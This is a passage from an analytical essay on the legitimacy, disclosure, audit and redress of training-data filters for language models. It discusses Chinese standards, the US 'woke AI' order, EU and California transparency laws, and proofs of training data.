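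China has gone furthest in regulating what goes into training data. A national standard on the basic safety of generative AI services took effect on 1 November 2025, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

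A related standard deals specifically with training data. According to CSET, the draft defined safety to include censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light. An appendix on the main risks of training data lists violations of "socialist core values" first, ahead of discrimination. The authorities issued a final version in April 2025, but CSET had found no public copy of the full text when it published its translation of the draft. If there is none, people cannot check what the standard requires developers to remove.

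According to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, another draft, from 2023, would have required developers to blacklist any source with more than 5% illegal or inappropriate content. If a magazine had 1,000 articles and 60 were forbidden, developers would have had to exclude the other 940 as well. Only 6% of the excluded articles would be forbidden ones, even if officials had classified every article correctly.

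The later version of that document, available in English as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, also tells providers to watch for models that could help create biological or chemical weapons. Many people outside China would accept that purpose, but grouping it with political censorship as "safety" does not make the censorship any more acceptable.

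The rules come from a state with legal power over the companies, so someone who thinks legal power is enough could consider them legitimate. On Lazar's account it is not enough, because the people subject to the rules cannot vote out those who make them. The content of the rules makes this worse, because a filter that removes criticism of the government also removes evidence that people would need to judge whether the government should have this power.

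### The US order on ideological neutrality

The United States has addressed political content through government purchasing. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be neutral tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms and loses its contract must pay for decommissioning the model.

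A government has to choose what it buys, and few people would want a tax office to use a partisan chatbot. Under the order, the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market. The order does not require anyone to remove texts from training data, and vendors can meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing their system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), specifications or test results. The Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy on distorted answers would apply beyond government purchases, so it needs a stronger justification.

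The difficulty is how the order defines neutrality. It describes DEI as including the suppression of facts, which almost everyone opposes, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Americans disagree about how far these concepts describe their country, so a rule that treats them as dogma is not neutral. And because pretraining is so expensive, a vendor might train a single model to meet the government's terms and sell it to everyone.

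Later guidance has softened parts of this. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget director, restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents and a way to report bad answers. They may also ask what the developer did in pretraining that affects factual accuracy, and whether it changed the model to comply with another government's rules. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

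The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, took longer to settle its terms. Its draft contract clause of March 2026 named DEI again (Gibson Dunn, *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements*, 2026). Contractors objected that they often resell models built by others. One industry group wrote that such contractors cannot generally guarantee that a model is neutral (quoted in Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026).

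The final clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026, while formal rulemaking continues. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, reports that the clause drops most of the wording on "unbiased AI principles" and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. It also keeps the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that meant. A rule whose meaning is unclear to a lawyer in the field fails Lazar's requirement that people know the rules in advance, and it leaves officials room to pressure a vendor they dislike.

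The order remains in force. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October that reminds defence officials that compliance is mandatory and gives them template contract language. Compared with China's rules, the American ones are public, cover only what the government buys and have changed in response to objections. These are advantages in how the government uses its power, but they do not make its definition of neutrality less partisan.

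### Two developers that chose for themselves

In June 2025 Elon Musk, head of the AI company xAI, wrote on X that the company would use its Grok model to rewrite the whole body of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and would then retrain on the result. He also asked X users to reply with "divisive facts" for training, by which he meant claims that were politically incorrect but true. The posts show what Musk intended, but they don't show that xAI has trained a model on such a corpus.

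The plan's aim is sensible, since the web is full of errors and every developer discards some of it. But rewriting gives a developer more control than filtering does. A filter might remove a newspaper's 1965 editorial against a civil rights law, while a rewrite could keep the editorial but change its argument. The model would then learn a false history of who believed what, and the corpus might contain nothing to contradict it. Grok would also be judging errors by standards it had learned from the old corpus and from xAI. The company's only evident authority would come from ownership, since the people who choose to answer Musk's posts are not a fair sample of the public.

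The Latvian company Tilde explained in a technical paper why it filtered the training data for its 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) argue that Russian state media pollute the web, and so language models, with falsehoods. They first excluded blacklisted websites, citing the work of bodies such as Latvia's media regulator. In the remaining Russian text, they still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda and "strong anti-Western pro-Russian sentiment", so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters and removed the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT topics. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

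Tilde has a good case for the blacklists. The danger is well documented, a public regulator had already judged many of these sites, and anyone can read the company's reasons. The clusters are harder to defend because Tilde's method, latent Dirichlet allocation, groups documents by the words that tend to occur together, which separates them by subject rather than opinion. A Russian journalist in exile who writes about the war uses many of the same words as state television. A filter meant to stop the Russian government's propaganda could also remove what gay Russians write about their own lives. The 5% figure measures how much text Tilde removed, but not how much of that text was propaganda.

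Tilde published the model's weights, so others can train it further on the missing material. This makes the filtering easier to reverse than it would be in a model that only its owner can change. It helps people who know about the gap and can pay for the training, but not someone who asks the model in Russian about the history of Ukraine.

### Borrowing rules from the courts

A developer that distrusts its own judgement could adopt standards that others have already tested. Stanford HAI's *Borrowing from the Law to Filter Training Data for Foundation Models* (2022) describes a proposal by Peter Henderson, Mark Krass and colleagues to do this for privacy and toxic language. They collected court opinions, statutes and other legal documents in a dataset called Pile of Law. Courts have long had to balance privacy against openness, and some of their rules would be simple to copy. For example,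 no US jurisdiction reveals Social Security numbers or children's names.

Other rules depend on context. US courts usually name the parties to a case but often give pseudonyms to victims of sexual assault and to asylum seekers who report torture. The researchers trained a model on such cases, and it predicted with 80% accuracy whether a paragraph from an immigration case should use a pseudonym. This suggests that a filter can learn an unwritten standard. But a 20% error rate is high when a mistake could expose an asylum seeker.

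The researchers also found that common toxicity filters remove much more than courts would. The filters could remove parts of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision that led to the desegregation of American schools, from Pile of Law. They were more likely to remove offensive language from a short text than from a long one, for no clear reason. A developer that compared its filter with court practice would at least notice such results and have to explain them.

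A developer that borrows courts' privacy rules to filter training data gains some legitimacy, because judges give public reasons and people can appeal. But courts made these rules to decide what to publish about the people in a case, and a model may combine details that were harmless where they first appeared. Courts also differ between countries, so the developer would still have to choose whose law to follow. Privacy rules give little guidance on political opinion, where a developer most needs an outside standard.

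### Hazardous details and political opinions

Suppose one developer removes laboratory methods for making a virus more infectious from its training data, and another removes arguments for reducing immigration. Most people would find the first filter much easier to accept, even if both removed the same number of documents and both developers wanted to prevent harm.

Removing methods for engineering viruses from training data differs from removing arguments against immigration mainly in the reasons developers could give. Almost anyone could fall victim to an engineered virus, so people of every party have a reason to want the methods kept from attackers. Developers would presumably remove arguments against immigration because they think the arguments are wrong or lead to bad policies, and people who find the arguments convincing have no reason to accept that.

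A filter on laboratory methods can be narrow because the methods have their own vocabulary, and a model can discuss vaccines or the history of epidemics without them. Arguments about immigration often appear in the same texts as wage statistics, crime reports and personal accounts, so removing the arguments also removes evidence that people on every side use.

It is easier to show that the virus filter is needed than to show the same for a filter on political arguments. Researchers can test whether an unfiltered model helps people carry out dangerous steps that they could not manage with a search engine. The harm from political arguments usually comes from persuading people, and researchers can measure persuasion and still be unable to show that it is harmful. Harm would be easier to show for organised deception, such as forged documents or fake news sites, than for an opinion.

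The virus filter is also easier to lift for people with a good reason to see what it removes. A vaccine researcher knows that the methods exist, can complain that the model lacks them, and could apply for access to a complete version, as Rathi and Radford suggest. But someone who has never come across the best arguments against immigration may not know what to ask for, and a developer could not sensibly check people's credentials before letting them read political arguments.

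These differences matter more than the subject does, as two less typical cases show. A church might train a model for its members on religious texts it approves of, and tell them so. This filter selects opinions, but its users know about it, share its purpose and can use another model. A government might remove every report of leaks at a chemical plant from training data on the grounds that the reports contain hazardous details. That reason sounds acceptable, but the filter would also keep the plant's neighbours from finding out that they were in danger.

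Narrowness does not make a filter legitimate if only one side could accept the reasons for it, since even deleting a single article can be unfair. If the reasons are acceptable, how far the developer may go depends on narrowness, evidence and reversibility. People's ability to object always matters, because objections are how anyone would find out that the reasons were false or that the filter had gone too far. Nearly everyone could share the purpose of the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, but that purpose does not justify removing non-technical writing about the pandemic, which historians and journalists could fairly ask to have restored.

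### If no selection can be neutral

One objection to requiring neutrality is that it would make every filter illegitimate, since every filter favours somebody. Leaving the corpus unfiltered would not be neutral either. Zuckerman, in *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), quotes Waight's remark that people wrongly talk as if AI learned from the internet in a neutral way. State media had shaped the Chinese web before any developer collected it, and a developer who refuses to filter gives the most influence to whoever publishes the most.

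The objection is right that filtering cannot be neutral in its effects, since no choice of corpus leaves every group and opinion equally well off. Removing virus methods, for example, disadvantages biologists more than poets. But political philosophers also discuss neutrality of justification, which requires only that the reasons for a rule do not assume that one side of a reasonable dispute is right. A speed limit affects people with long commutes more than people who work at home, but the reason for it does not depend on a view about how anyone should live. The virus filter can meet this standard, but a filter that removed the tram line's critics for being wrong could not, because that reason takes a side in the dispute.

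Justification is not perfectly neutral either. Someone has to decide which disputes are reasonable, and people who lose that argument will say the decision was political. Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, argues that government by algorithm raises new difficulties for the idea of neutral justification. Still, people can recognise clear cases even when they disagree about borderline ones. Of Tilde's two complaints about the Russian text, the one about fabricated reports on Ukraine is clear, because readers of any politics have a reason to object to them. The complaint about "anti-Western sentiment" is borderline, because that is an opinion people may hold honestly.

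If a developer can't find a reason for removing disputed material that all sides could accept, it can keep the material and add good sources from the other side, or state openly that it built the model for people who share a particular outlook. Tilde could have removed the blacklisted sites and kept the exiled journalists' work. If that had left some propaganda in the corpus, Tilde could have added more independent reporting in Russian about the same events.

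## Disclosure, audit and redress

People can object to a filter only if they find out about it. If a developer removed reports of leaks at a chemical plant, the plant's neighbours would have to learn of the removal before they could ask the developer to restore the reports. The European Union and California now require developers to publish information about their training data. Both laws deal mainly with what the data contains, but someone judging a filter needs to know what the developer removed.

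### What an outsider would need to know

An outsider could judge a filter fairly well with answers to seven questions:

- Target: what should the filter remove, and what lies just outside that?
- Rule: which words, classifier or instructions pick out the texts?
- Threshold: how high must a text score before the filter removes it?
- Error rates: what share of the removed texts are mistakes, and what share of the target stays in?
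- Amount: how much did the filter remove, in total and from each language and subject?
- Reasons: why did the developer want the material gone, and what alternatives did it consider?
- Approval: who made the decision, and when?

One answer is rarely enough on its own. Suppose the developer that removed 320 critical texts about the tram line had a corpus of 500 million documents. It could truthfully announce that the texts its quality filter removed on that subject made up less than 0.0001% of the corpus. Only a breakdown by subject and opinion would show that the filter had removed 80% of the criticism.

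Error rates take the most work to supply. An auditor who reads 1,000 randomly chosen removals can estimate the share that were mistakes to within about three percentage points. Finding what the filter missed takes much more reading. In the earlier example of a filter that caught 95% of 500,000 targets, about one in 20,000 of the remaining documents was a target. An auditor would have to read about 60,000 of those documents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one target.

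### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the required form. The form covers every stage from pretraining to post-training, but not documents that a finished model looks up. Companies tick one of three ranges for the amount of text, name the large public datasets they used, and list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content scraped, or fewer for small companies. They don't have to disclose the proportions in which they mixed the sources.

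In the only part of the form that deals directly with removal, companies must describe in general terms how they avoid or remove content that is illegal in the EU, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. The instructions exclude "data selection practices" from this description. Papers on virology are normally legal, so a company could run a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* without mentioning it there. In another field, companies that used only part of a large public dataset describe their "general approach" to selecting that part. This might cover some filters, but a company could probably answer in a phrase.

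The other answers reveal little about removal, because they describe the data after filtering. A newspaper missing from the list of domains may have blocked the company's crawler, supplied too little text to make the list, or been removed by a filter. The top range for text begins at 10 trillion tokens and has no upper limit, so a company would tick the same box whether it kept a corpus of 40 trillion tokens or cut it to 20 trillion.

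The Commission chose this level of detail partly to protect trade secrets, including exactly how companies curate their data. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* argues that trade secrecy cannot justify every omission, and that people need to know about steps such as filtering to exercise their rights. The Commission's own aims support this, since it wants the summaries to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data, and to help researchers evaluate the model's limitations. Neither group can do that well without knowing what the developer removed.

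Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, can demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It checks whether companies have filled in the form correctly, but not whether a particular work was in the corpus. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before August 2025.

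Companies were slow to comply before they faced fines. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries and found five, none from a major provider (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's website *GPAI Training Transparency*, which grew out of the January search, listed 80 summaries. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which the researchers could find none, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Office is investigating compliance.

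The AI Accountability Lab has graded 64 of the summaries. The best grades went to small or publicly minded projects such as Pleias, OpenLLM France and the Swiss AI Initiative. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic got a C or C+ for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness. These grades measure how well a company filled in the form. Only 17 of the 242 checks that Blankvoort and colleagues devised concern data processing, so even an A+ is weak evidence that a company has explained its filters.

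OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes filtering mostly in general terms. OpenAI filtered its text "for quality and safety", but the summary does not define either word or say how much text was removed. It says measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules and classifiers, without confirming that either was used. Where the form calls for a list of domains, OpenAI names types of site, such as patent repositories and legal resources. The most specific exclusion concerns piracy. OpenAI used a US government list of notorious markets as a signal when deciding which sites to leave out. The list is public, so outsiders can look up the likely targets.

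### California's AB 2013 and the challenge from xAI

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems that the public can use, including free ones, if they were released in 2022 or later. It requires a "high-level summary" of the training datasets on twelve topics (FindLaw, 2025). The ninth is whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose. Filtering counts as processing, but a developer could comply by writing only that it processed the data to improve quality. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required developers to describe the cleaning, not just state whether it took place.

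*Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* criticises the final law for requiring developers to disclose minor details, such as when they first used each dataset, but not to report dangerous material or how they filtered it. For biological weapons, these priorities are backwards, because the public has more interest in whether a filter works than in when a company first used a dataset.

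The first filings were as general as the law allows. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs. It mentions steps to reduce personal information and "a variety of techniques" for making models more accurate. It does not mention safety filtering, though it refers readers to the company's system cards, the technical reports OpenAI publishes with its models. OpenAI's statement that it filtered GPT-6 Astra's training data for safety is in the European summary.

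AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. The state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). A federal appeals court is now considering how much detail the state can demand. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that its datasets are trade secrets "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argues that the law is too vague and violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak.

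California answers that the summaries are factual information about a product, which states have more freedom to require. In MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), the attorney general calls this information "classic commercial speech" because it helps consumers choose between models. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes a brief from a free speech organisation, supports the state and argues that the law does not appear to burden xAI unduly.

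In March 2026, a district judge refused to block the law while the case continues. The appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and one judge asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. By 28 November the court had not ruled, and the law remained in force.

The dispute matters for filters too, although xAI is mostly trying to keep its data sources secret. Popular AI reports the company's argument that even a partial account of those sources could show rivals what data to collect. A detailed account of a quality filter would reveal more, because rivals could copy the method. But California defends the law partly as a way for people to see where a model's biases might come from, and filters are one cause of bias. If that reason justifies disclosing sources, it also supports disclosing what a developer removed from them, though perhaps not the exact filtering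 rule.

### Contents without reasons

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces both laws partly to academics who campaigned for "nutrition facts for AI". Such a label helps people who object to something being in the training data, as an illustrator may object to the use of drawings. It is less helpful to people worried about what the developer filtered out.

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even a complete list of a dataset's contents would not make developers accountable, because it would not show why they chose one source over another or how anyone could contest the choice. For example, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each run crawlers, but outsiders do not know how these crawlers find pages or decide which to collect first. Developers also improvise many decisions as they build datasets and later describe the process as orderly,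 which hides the points where they could have chosen differently.

This criticism is sound, and it applies even more strongly to filters. A list of removed documents would not show whether a developer set its threshold after measuring errors or because the first results looked about right. But reasons are easy to invent afterwards, so they need checking against the contents too. The most useful evidence would be records made during the work, such as which thresholds a team tried, what each one removed and why the team chose the one it did. Rathi and Radford did something like this when they admitted choosing most of their labelling cut-offs by looking at the results.

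Transparency scores have the same weakness as the laws. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index gives companies a point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose. The average score fell from 58 the year before to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, and Orr notes that training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least. Yet the index can give full credit for very general statements. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic got the point for how it acquires data by listing broad sources, such as public web pages, paid contractors and users who had opted in, and by stating that it runs a crawler. Because that point covers only collection, a company could earn it without revealing anything it had removed.

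When O'Brien and colleagues announced the open release of *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025, they wrote that some companies reported filtering for safety, as OpenAI did for its open model GPT-OSS, but that none described their method, how much data they removed or the measured effect on the model. Chen and colleagues have since reported some of these details for a research model in Anthropic's experiment with weapons data. The table compares what O'Brien's team published with what the two laws require and what OpenAI has disclosed about GPT-6 Astra in Europe.

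| | *Deep Ignorance* | EU form | AB 2013 | GPT-6 Astra summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons | Illegal content only | Not required | "Quality and safety", personal data, piracy |
| Rule | Blocklist and classifier, described in detail | General description, illegal content only | Whether data was processed | Types of tool |
| Threshold | 0.0105 | Not required | Not required | Not given |
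| Error rates | Measured on test documents | Not required | Not required | Not given |
| Amount removed | Given for each stage | Not required | Not required | Not given |
| Reasons | Explained at length | Not required | Purpose of processing | A few words |
| Approval | Named researchers | Not required | Not required | Not given |

The comparison somewhat favors *Deep Ignorance*, because its researchers had no product to protect and fewer worries about lawsuits. *Deep Ignorance* also notes that companies have commercial and legal reasons to keep quiet about pretraining. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* raises a similar concern, that a training-data summary published under Europe's rules could expose a company to copyright claims in the United States. But a filter's thresholds, its error rates and the name of whoever approved it would be little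 help to a copyright plaintiff, so this concern doesn't explain why companies leave them out.

Outsiders sometimes learn about exclusions by accident. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet from Surge AI, a contractor, that told workers which sites to use and which to avoid when helping to fine-tune Claude. Anyone could open the spreadsheet until Business Insider noticed it. The list concerned post-training, not the pretraining corpus, but it shows that such rules can be written in a form that people could read and dispute.

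### How to check what a developer claims

Open corpora are the easiest to check. Dodge and colleagues could rebuild C4 without its word-list filter only because both the list and the original web snapshot were public. Even when the filtered and unfiltered versions of a corpus are both public, outsiders have to trust the developer's statement that it trained the model on that corpus and nothing else.

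When a company keeps its training corpus secret, researchers can look for traces of the corpus in the model, as Waight and colleagues did by having models complete phrases from Chinese state media. Such tests don't need the company's cooperation, but they work best for text that appears many times. They also measure what remains in the model after training, so a company can defeat them by teaching the model not to recite its sources.

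A trusted auditor could inspect the corpus itself under a promise of confidentiality. This would protect trade secrets, but the auditor would need some way to know that the files on the company's servers are the ones it used. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a solution in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), which they call a proof of training data. It works roughly like this:

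1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records which data it used, in what order. It commits to these records with a cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them.
2. After training, the developer gives the records to the verifier, who picks some stretches of the training run.
3. The verifier repeats those stretches with the recorded data and checks that the weights come out almost the same.
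4. The verifier also tests whether the saved models predict the recorded data unusually well just after they trained on it, as models normally do. This can expose a developer that lists documents it never used.

Repeating a training run on different chips produces slightly different weights because the chips round numbers differently, and a dishonest developer could hide small changes within that margin. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, narrowed the margin by recording how the original run rounded numbers. They reproduced the training of GPT-2, a small language model, exactly on different types of chip. Other researchers are working on zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer prove that it followed the stated procedure without revealing the data. These proofs require so much extra computation that early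 demonstrations used very small networks.

### Why omissions are harder to prove

It is harder to prove that a corpus doesn't contain an article than to prove that it does, because the developer has to account for everything the model trained on, rather than produce one article and show that the model trained on it.

The completion test can show that a phrase was in the training data more easily than it can show that the phrase was absent. Suppose a model can finish 10% of the phrases in its training data and none of the others. One success shows that the phrase was there, but one failure only lowers the probability from 50% to 47%. If the model also failed on 99 other phrases from the same source, that would almost rule the source out, provided the failures were independent. If the model could finish only 3% of the phrases, near the lower end of what Waight and colleagues found, a hundred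 failures would still leave a probability of about 5% that the source was used. The failures would not be independent if the company had trained the model not to recite text, because the model would then fail on every phrase for the same reason.

Courts can order a company to hand over records, but they also struggle to tell whether those records are complete. In a copyright case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used for training. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, the judge found it "rather fanciful" that there were no others. The judge could doubt the list because it was so short. A list of 9,000 issues with 500 missing would have looked much more convincing.

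Proofs of training data can help expose a large undeclared dataset, but they can miss a few banned documents. If a verifier reruns 20 randomly chosen segments out of the 1,000 in a training run, and the developer secretly added text to 100 of the 1,000, the verifier has about an 88% chance of picking at least one altered segment. If the developer added text to only one segment, the chance is 2%.

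A developer may claim to have left something out, such as methods for making weapons, but users may have the opposite worry, that it removed more than it admits. A proof of training data does not address this worry, because it covers what went into the model and not what the developer had available. The developer would also have to commit to the unfiltered collection and the filter's code, so that an auditor could rerun the filter and compare the result with the corpus. Rerunning a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would take little computation compared with training. This check would still miss anything the developer's crawler never collected, so a developer could hide a political filter in the crawler.

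Testing what a model knows is no substitute, because the model may lack knowledge for reasons other than filtering, and it may answer correctly even if a filter removed most of the relevant text.

### Openness about hazards

Publishing everything about a filter can defeat its purpose. An attacker could use a blocklist for biological weapons to learn which terms to look up. Publishing the classifier instead might be worse, since the attacker could run it over a library of papers and read the highest-scoring ones. O'Brien and colleagues could be relatively open because they filtered a harmless stand-in. A company that filters real weapons methods has a better reason to keep the details secret.

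That reason only justifies withholding hazardous details. The company could still publish in general terms what the filter targets, how much it removed, its error rates, why the company used it and who approved it, because none of this would help anyone make a weapon. The reason also doesn't apply to a filter on political opinions, since a list of the removed articles would give readers arguments they can already find elsewhere. The developer of such a filter might worry that propagandists would use the published rule to evade it. It could keep the exact threshold secret and still publish examples of what it removed.

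Graded disclosure, which gives different people different amounts of detail, would fit these distinctions. Europe already has an early form of it. A voluntary code of practice supplements the public summary with a more detailed Model Documentation Form (Dehshiri, 2025, *Addressing GDPR's Shortcomings in AI Training Data Transparency with the AI Act*). The AI Act also requires most providers to keep technical documentation on how they selected and filtered their data, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The regulator can therefore learn about a filter that the public summary leaves out, but the public has to trust the regulator to request the documentation.

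A fuller disclosure scheme might have three levels. Everyone would see a general description of the filter, its measured errors and a sample of the harmless documents it had removed. Vetted researchers could also test the filter on their own documents, and a small number of auditors with security clearance would see the blocklist and the hazardous documents removed. The developer could also publish a hash of the secret list, which would not reveal its contents but would let auditors confirm later that they had received the list actually used.

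The Commission encourages companies to tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular web domain. This voluntary service could serve as a fourth element, and companies could extend it to removals, so that a newspaper could ask whether a filter had excluded its articles. Answering questions about a whole newspaper would be fairly safe, but answering them about single scientific papers would let an attacker submit papers one by one to find out which the company considered dangerous.

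Secrecy also makes abuse easier. An official could call the reports of the chemical leaks hazardous and so hide their removal from everyone but the auditors. Graded disclosure therefore works only if the auditors are independent of both the company and the government, and are allowed to say publicly that a filter goes beyond its stated purpose, without revealing the dangerous material.

### Who can complain, and what can be put right

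Existing complaint routes mostly serve people who object to having their work or personal data in a training corpus. A photographer who suspects that a company trained on her pictures can sue. The AI Office will not settle the dispute for her, and the Law Society of Ireland says she would have to prove both that the company used her work and that this infringed her rights. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* says people can request a copy of their personal data or ask for its deletion, but that these rights are limited and that acting on such requests for training data can be complex. OpenAI lets people ask it to remove some personal information from ChatGPT's responses, which is easier than removing it from the model.

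Someone whose writing was filtered out has a much weaker position. Nobody has a general right to appear in a company's corpus, and such a right would make it impossible to filter spam. A community whose dialect a filter mistakes for abuse might have a claim under discrimination law, but it would need evidence of the filter's errors, which the company normally keeps private. A user who acted on a wrong answer would have to prove even more: that a gap in the training data caused the answer, that a filter caused the gap, and that the company should have known.

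Regulators are poorly placed to help people affected by an unfair filter. The EU's AI Office can punish a missing or defective training-data summary, but a company that accurately describes an unfair filter has met this duty. Under the AI Act, companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office about breaches, but members of the public who notice a gap have no equivalent route. California's attorney general can act against a bad summary, but AB 2013 gives no basis for acting against a bad filter. US federal agencies are somewhat better placed, because they must ask vendors for a way to report bad answers.

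A first complaint would naturally go to the developer. To handle it properly, the developer would need a record of what its filter removed, including each document's source, its score and the rule that caught it. Without this record, the developer could not tell a librarian who asked about missing pandemic reporting whether the filter had removed it. The developer could not keep every text, since some are illegal to possess, but a hash and a category would be enough for those. An outside panel could hear appeals when the developer refused to restore something.

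Restoring material to a finished model is often technically easier than removing it. A developer can let a hosted model search a database of the missing documents, or add them to the weights cheaply through further training, although testing a widely used model afterwards would cost far more. Pretraining again on a better corpus would integrate the material more fully, but it is so expensive that a developer would normally wait for its next model. Other people can do the extra training on an open model, but they cannot recall the copies already in use.

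The remedy should depend on who was harmed and how badly. If a filter had wrongly excluded a newspaper, the developer could correct the rule and include the paper next time. If it had left a model with no record that Relyvrio had been withdrawn, patients could not wait for the next model. The developer would have to give the current model the withdrawal notice with every relevant question, then check that its answers had changed. The developer might also have to contact people who had already asked about the drug, as a pharmacy does after a recall, because those who did not ask again would not see the corrected answer.
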